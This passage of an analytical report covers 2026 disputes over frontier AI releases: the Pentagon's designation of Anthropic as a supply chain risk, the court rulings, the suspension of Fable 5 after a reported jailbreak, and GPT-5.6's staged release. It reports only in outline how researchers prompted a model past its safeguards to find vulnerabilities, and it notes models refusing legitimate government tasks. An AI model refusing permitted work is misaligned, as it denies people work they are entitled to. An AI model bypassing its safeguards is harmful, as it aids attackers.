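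On 5 June, President Trump added legal force to this pressure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". As far as the law permits, they must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the directive as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

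That reading is fair but incomplete, because Trump also required that the systems be reliable, robust and controllable, and that agencies test them rigorously. EPIC, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The passage most important for release decisions requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander would reasonably want this, since a supplier that can switch off a tool during an operation has a power over soldiers' lives that nobody gave it. But a developer may also need to withdraw a model for safety. If it discovered a dangerous fault in a model in military use, it could not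 withdraw the model on its own, and would need the government's approval to make a substantial repair.

The directive seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's full discretion over its safety software, which can block a request and which OpenAI says it will keep updating. The directive can be carried out through "contractual clauses or other means", and lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) expect its policies to become contract requirements. OpenAI's control may therefore depend on the next amendment to its contract.

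### Did doubts about reliability change anything?

OpenAI says it did not seek classified work at first because its "safeguards and systems" were not ready. If so, a judgement about readiness delayed a deployment. But this is the company's own account, given while it was defending a deal that its chief executive considered rushed.

OpenAI has since written reliability into its policy. In July it published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) with a set of principles, which also apply to its existing Pentagon work. These require AI in national security to be "reliable enough for the purpose" and people to keep meaningful judgement over critical decisions. OpenAI gives no error rate for any purpose. It intends to decide case by case and build precedents, which it will share inside the company.

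The principles also weaken OpenAI's limit on weapons. In February OpenAI promised "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. In July it wrote that appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", as long as people set the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. Uses related to targeting get "heightened scrutiny" but are not excluded. OpenAI calls the two documents consistent. A weapon that picks its own targets within limits set by an officer would seem to break the February promise but could satisfy the July principles.

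Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might use their models where the technology was unreliable, and Albergotti reports that the Pentagon rejected their requests for more control. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post describes the Pentagon as unwilling to let developers' warnings about unreliable AI in weapons limit its options. In that dispute, the concern about reliability changed which companies supplied the Pentagon but not what it demanded. In February, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, though it did so after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

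The 2025 contracts gave developers another way to raise such concerns by requiring them to provide "risk forecasting" about their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the companies' forecasts so far had contained little evidence. She prefers independent assessments. Developers know their models better than anyone, so their warnings are useful, but a company competing with seven others for the same work has little reason to volunteer an unfavorable forecast.

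On GenAI.mil, the limits depend on the kind of work. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. But NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* pointed out that the launch announcement lists "planning" among the uses without specifying whether that includes military operations, and does not mention whether OpenAI's contractual restrictions apply.

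Trump's directive may eventually produce firmer criteria. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. That deadline fell five months after the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight companies.

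## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Of the four developers that signed Pentagon contracts in mid-2025, only Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts and quoted emails and memoranda from both sides. Lin ruled for Anthropic, so her choice of quotations may favour the company, but neither side disputes the order of events.

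### From contract to ban

Anthropic was an established supplier by then. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. The July 2025 contract was to run for two years.

Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial version's. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Before March 2026 the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic.

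In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language by email. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

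The dispute escalated after an overseas military operation. Media reports in the court record identify it as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. The government's record doesn't make clear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the operation was right. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

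On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Invoking the Act would treat Claude as essential to the military, which conflicts with designating it too dangerous for the military to use.

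Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

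The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, 180 days later.

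It is unclear how fully the government removed Claude. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking Claude off its systems. But government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended, and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government kept using Claude Gov after the designation.

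### Not reliable enough, or wrong

A supplier may withhold a use because its product can't yet do the job well enough, which is a readiness objection. Amodei made one about weapons when he told Michael that Claude couldn't conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He made another about surveillance, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Tests could in principle support or refute both claims.

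Anthropic's main argument about surveillance was a moral objection, meaning that the use would be wrong even if the model worked. Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still damage democracy. A more reliable model would strengthen this objection, because the surveillance would work better.

If tests showed that a drone guided by Claude misidentified people less often than trained soldiers did in the same conditions, Anthropic's reliability objection would be much weaker. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill would still object. Anthropic's expertise also matters more to its reliability objection than to its objection to surveillance, because it probably knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails but has no special knowledge of how closely a democracy should be allowed to watch its citizens.

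Anthropic mixed an argument about reliability with one about conscience. In his public statement, Amodei said that some uses were beyond what today's technology can "safely and reliably do", and that the company could not accept the terms "in good conscience". In her account of the talks, Lin mentions no error rate or test result that would have led Anthropic to lift its limit on weapons, and she doesn't mention the Pentagon proposing one. With such a criterion, the Pentagon could have answered the objection with evidence, and outsiders could have judged how much of it was really about reliability.

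### The Pentagon's reply

Officials answered mainly that the state decides how its military may lawfully use a tool. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. This argument is a strong answer to the moral objection, since voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepted much of it, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it doesn't answer the readiness objection, because the authority to order a use doesn't make a model any better at it.

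The other reply was that a refusal could get people killed. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and she treated the call as part of an offer to make exceptions.

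The warning that Anthropic could disable Claude turned out to be wrong. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once it runs on Pentagon systems. Updating Claude means supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

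A model could still refuse because of how Anthropic had trained it. Tests would probably catch a common refusal, but they can miss a rare one. If a model refuses none of 1,000 independent test prompts, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it refuses fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar requests, and one of those refusals could come during a missile attack. The Pentagon therefore had its own objection on readiness grounds, that a model may not be reliable enough for combat if it sometimes declines a lawful order.

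A customer with that worry can buy a different model. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that the government could stop buying from the company whenever it wanted, but only through the procurement system Congress had built. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its supplier. The lawsuits were about whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk.

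### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under section 4713 can challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. The definitions below come from Lin's order and from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

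| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
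| Court that heard the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld two to one, 25 September 2026 |

The courts had already differed in the spring. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her, including Trump's order to the agencies. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's access to AI during a war. They said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". The company had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

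### Why the California court struck down the designation

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read it as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly while negotiating a contract. The government feared that a company so hostile in public might sabotage its own model, but it had no evidence that Anthropic would. Many other software suppliers could also hide changes in an update. Lin wrote that Anthropic differed from them because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms.

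The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law required. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had changed the rule.

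Anthropic saw the reasons for its designation only after it had sued. Lin found that this violated Anthropic's right to due process, and that advance notice mattered because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works.

She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and Trump and Hegseth attacked its ideology when they announced the bans. The judge did not believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Days before the bans, Hegseth had threatened to treat its services as essential, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun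 using Mythos.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers had already described a much narrower ban, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

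### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other one

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, within the meaning of section 4713, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. RedState quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that it does so "with noble intentions". In his view, the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. He thought his ruling was consistent with Lin's because the word "adversary" in section 3252 implies hostility.

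Katsas also accepted the Pentagon's worry about refusals. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Lin had described the same restrictions as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Both can be right, because Anthropic can't control a model the Pentagon already has but could train the next one differently.

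The majority noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer object that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In California, the government kept raising an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that safety training can interfere with legitimate public work.

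The majority thought urgency excused the lack of notice, because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It saw no link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and held that the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum gives this some support, since it required Anthropic to accept the term and, as far as the record shows, did not require it to keep quiet. But finding no link at all seems too strong, because Michael's memorandum lists statements to the press among the things that raised the risk.

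Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

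The word "manipulate" can certainly cover training a model, but it then covers almost everything a developer does. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that Anthropic's rehearing request quotes the majority as defining the word as "arrange, operate, or control", and every supplier arranges how its product works. The main protection left is that the Pentagon must also find a significant risk to national security and no milder remedy, but the D.C. Circuit reviewed those findings with much more deference than Lin had shown.

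### What a supplier can still refuse

If only the supplier's action counts, it makes no difference under section 4713 whether Anthropic withheld a use because it considered the model unreliable or because it considered the use immoral. For example, a developer might discover that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers in thermal images, and train it to decline to pick targets from them. Most engineers would call this responsible. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon could treat it as manipulation, and could exclude the developer if it judged the refusals dangerous enough. The Pentagon might well welcome the warning instead, but it would be free to decide either way.

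The same reasoning could apply to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's control over its safety software, for example, lets it change what its product will do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, asks whether a logistics company would become a risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. That example stretches the ruling, which concerned a product's design, but it shows why contractors are nervous. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also complains of the uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

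As far as these rulings go, a developer can still decline to sell to the Pentagon, but refusing a term risks losing business from its other customers' defence work as well. National Law Review advises contractors to treat the order against Anthropic as still in force, find out where they use its technology, directly or indirectly, and expect requests to remove it. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the bans before Lin suspended them, so a designation can do damage before any court has reviewed it. Other developers will have noticed, and some may decide to leave a doubtful use unrestricted and say nothing about its faults.

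Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon. They also didn't decide whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel a developer to supply a model without limits, because Hegseth chose the designations instead. It is also unclear how the D.C. Circuit would treat a limit that exists only in a contract, if the supplier could prove that it had trained no such limit into the model.

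The full D.C. Circuit may still overturn the panel's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked it to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Such requests usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected this one to succeed because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

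## What happens when the government asks for a release to be delayed?

In spring 2026, while the Pentagon was in court over Anthropic's limits on Claude, other officials began to worry that models would reach users too early. In April, Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model it said could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. It gave Mythos only to Project Glasswing, a small consortium whose members could use it to find and fix weaknesses. According to Westword, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations.

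President Trump had mostly left AI developers alone until then. Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one draft of a new order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May because he thought the order "could've been a blocker". On 2 June, he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

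### Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to any "covered frontier model". Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. The director of the NSA decides which models are above it, after consulting other officials such as the White House's National Cyber Director. Because only hacking ability counts, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, or one whose only problem was that it exceeded its instructions.

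Everything the order offers developers is voluntary. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This period comes before the partners get access, so a developer that followed every step might keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days, although Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, described it as a review 30 days before release. The Pentagon's 30-day rule starts at public release, so the government could ask a developer to wait a month before launch and then reward it for speed.

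The order sets no condition that a model must meet before release, and no procedure for cases where officials dislike what they find. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later.

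The NSA is probably the agency best able to judge a model's hacking ability. But it had reportedly begun using Mythos that spring, so the official who decides which models need special handling also runs one of the developers' customers. Whatever the tests show, the agency benefits from seeing a model before almost anyone else.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check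 users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

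Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, and the government does not seem to have published any evidence against it. If the result is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

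Officials had a more serious reason to worry about the underlying model. Financial Express' *Trump admin asks OpenAI to 'stagger' GPT 5.6 release* cites Senator Mark Warner, who said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos took only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems. This second-hand account describes a test of Mythos, not public use of Fable 5. Still, someone who defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have had Mythos 5, so it mattered how much the Amazon method unlocked. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. It said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

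An export control was also a poor tool for this problem because a rule about nationality stops only foreigners, and a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. The NSA itself reportedly lost access to Mythos because of the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality, though such controls would do little to make a model safer.

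Access returned in steps, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. The main new safeguard was a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

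According to Anthropic, testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old ones too, it is unclear which criterion Fable 5 failed on 12 June and met on 30 June, and nobody has published one. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier or these promises did more to end the suspension. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the suspension as ending in a "fragile truce".

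Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It said this directive met none of these standards. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. A rule that allowed no jailbreaks at all would probably have that effect, but the government never stated its rule, so Anthropic had to guess what it was arguing against.

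The company has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily other people could find the method. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. However, the companies drafting it sell the models whose jailbreaks it would grade, and Queensland Health's payroll project showed how easily people with a stake in the result can lower a grade.

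### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes a post from that day in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "bad news" that the models would launch in a limited preview at the government's request. Financial Express, citing The Information, reports that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not name them.

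Accounts differ on who chose these organisations. Gold, citing The Information, reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the organisations only as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The memo is probably closer to what happened, since OpenAI had more reason to soften its wording in public. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

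The stated reason was security. Gold's source said both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The government published no test results, but OpenAI did. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and some building blocks for an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI judged it below the Critical threshold in its safety framework. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

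OpenAI's framework therefore did not require the company to limit the launch to 20 customers. But OpenAI wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. It may have wanted to phase the release to some extent anyway, so it is unclear how much of the delay the government caused.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. As with Fable 5, neither side published the condition the model had met. OpenAI had accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release within weeks. It did not want this process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI hoped to agree a "repeatable process" with the administration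 instead.

It is also hard to know how freely OpenAI agreed. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with officials on the launch since before the directive to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to its rival. These accounts can both be true. A company that had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight would have seen a wait of a few weeks as a small sacrifice.

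### Who decides, and by what rules?

The White House says it does not approve releases. An official told CNBC in July that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This accurately describes the executive order, but not the directive to Anthropic, which was legally binding, and it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo.

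CNBC's anonymous sources, however, said the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models, and one said future lists of partners would need explicit government approval. Another report of approval concerned Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up that week. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, but has no say over access.

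Quartz (2026) judged that the administration had gone well beyond the order's voluntary framework. This is only partly true of the choice of early users, because the order invites officials and developers to choose them together. But the order has no provision for asking a company to delay a public launch until officials are satisfied.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and discussed it with companies three days later. They did not plan to publish it and would show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The tests and thresholds are classified, but The Next Web reports that the framework itself is not. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

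There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, because a list of hacking tasks could help attackers and developers could train their models on it. But officials could publish who decides, how long the decision can take, what happens after a bad result and how a developer can appeal, without revealing the tasks. A columnist at Semafor pointed out that nobody approves medicines or cars using secret tests, but suspected that the government had no settled method to keep secret yet.

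Secrecy may also affect competition. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a small developer that officials have not briefed would have to decide whether to join a process without knowing what it involves.

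### British testers and the autumn releases

In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a different kind of delay, in sharing models with British testers. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report on 25 September that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. That is a reason to repair American systems first, but it has no bearing on whether a model is ready for release. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the institute has to wait, the developer may have to decide on a release without input from one of the few testers that answer to neither the company nor the US government.

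CAISI is not an obvious substitute. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear officials will alter or mute its findings.

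As of early December, no later request on the scale of June's seems to have become public. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out by mid-November. The best-known delays of the autumn were OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in general releases, and both appear to have been the companies' own decisions.

The administration's tone had changed too. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports Clayton as saying that government should be informed at each step while "not holding people back". The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on subjects including standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times'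 *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's effort to remove barriers to AI, as one of the force's vice chairs.

### A missing check, or a second discretionary decision?

A defender of the June interventions could argue that the government provided a check that developers lacked. A company loses revenue each week it waits, but it does not suffer all the harm if attackers use its model to shut down a hospital. Only the government can test a model against classified systems. It can also ask every leading developer to wait, which addresses Anthropic's argument that a careful company gains little by pausing alone. In June, the government held back the strongest new models of two rival developers within two weeks of each other.

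But Anthropic had already worked with US officials to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the directive followed a report by researchers at another company. The government would have to show what it learned in the three days after launch that its own testers had missed.

Critics see one discretionary decision replacing another. Brad Carson, who heads the pro-safety political group Public First, told Gold that the government may recall dangerous models, but he called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The Center for American Progress considers the result equivalent to a licensing regime, and dangerous in the hands of a president with a history of retaliation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to the restrictions themselves. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warns against departing from a strategy of winning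 the AI race through innovation. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in general performance. If models like Kimi K3 also match American models at hacking, holding back the American ones will protect people only briefly.

The government also treated the two developers very differently, though officials reportedly considered their models about equally capable. Anthropic received a binding order that took effect immediately, while OpenAI got consultation and a preview. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, so officials may have been retaliating. A more innocent possible explanation is that Fable 5 was already in use, and officials have less time to consult when they believe a product on sale is dangerous than when they are discussing a future launch.

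For Fable 5, the published evidence favours the critics, because other models stayed on the market even though they could do what the Amazon report described. There is too little evidence on GPT-5.6 to favour either side. An official can find a real danger without having a written criterion, so the defenders and the critics may each be partly right.

Dated test records would help most. If government testers had found before 12 June that a jailbroken Fable 5 could do something that GPT-5.5 could not, the directive would look much more reasonable. If the records were too sensitive to publish, officials could show them to a congressional committee with security clearances. The next few covered models will also provide evidence, since the NSA should now have a threshold that it fixed before testing them. If models with similar scores wait for similar periods regardless of which company made them,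 the critics' case becomes weaker. The names of the organisations that officials refused as early users, with the reasons, would show whether officials chose early users on security grounds or out of favouritism.

It would also help to know what people did with the delay. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its public release is delayed by 13 days. If early users repair 30 flaws a day, they will have fixed 390 by the release, and the delay will have protected many people. If they repair three a day, 961 flaws will remain.

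## Which arrangements have kept a release decision independent of pressure?

In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans may receive a vaccine, published a condition that COVID-19 vaccines had to meet before release. It did so four weeks before a presidential election and against the president's wishes, and no vaccine was released until it had met the condition. The officials who suspended Fable 5, by contrast, never published a condition for its return.

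### The two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines

The US government was a customer as well as a regulator. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. President Trump also repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November.

The FDA can authorise emergency use on less evidence than a full licence requires. In June it had told manufacturers to show that a vaccine was at least 50 percent effective. It then wanted to also require a median follow-up of two months, so that at least half of trial participants would have been observed for at least two months after their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and with shorter follow-up the agency might also mistake brief protection for lasting protection.

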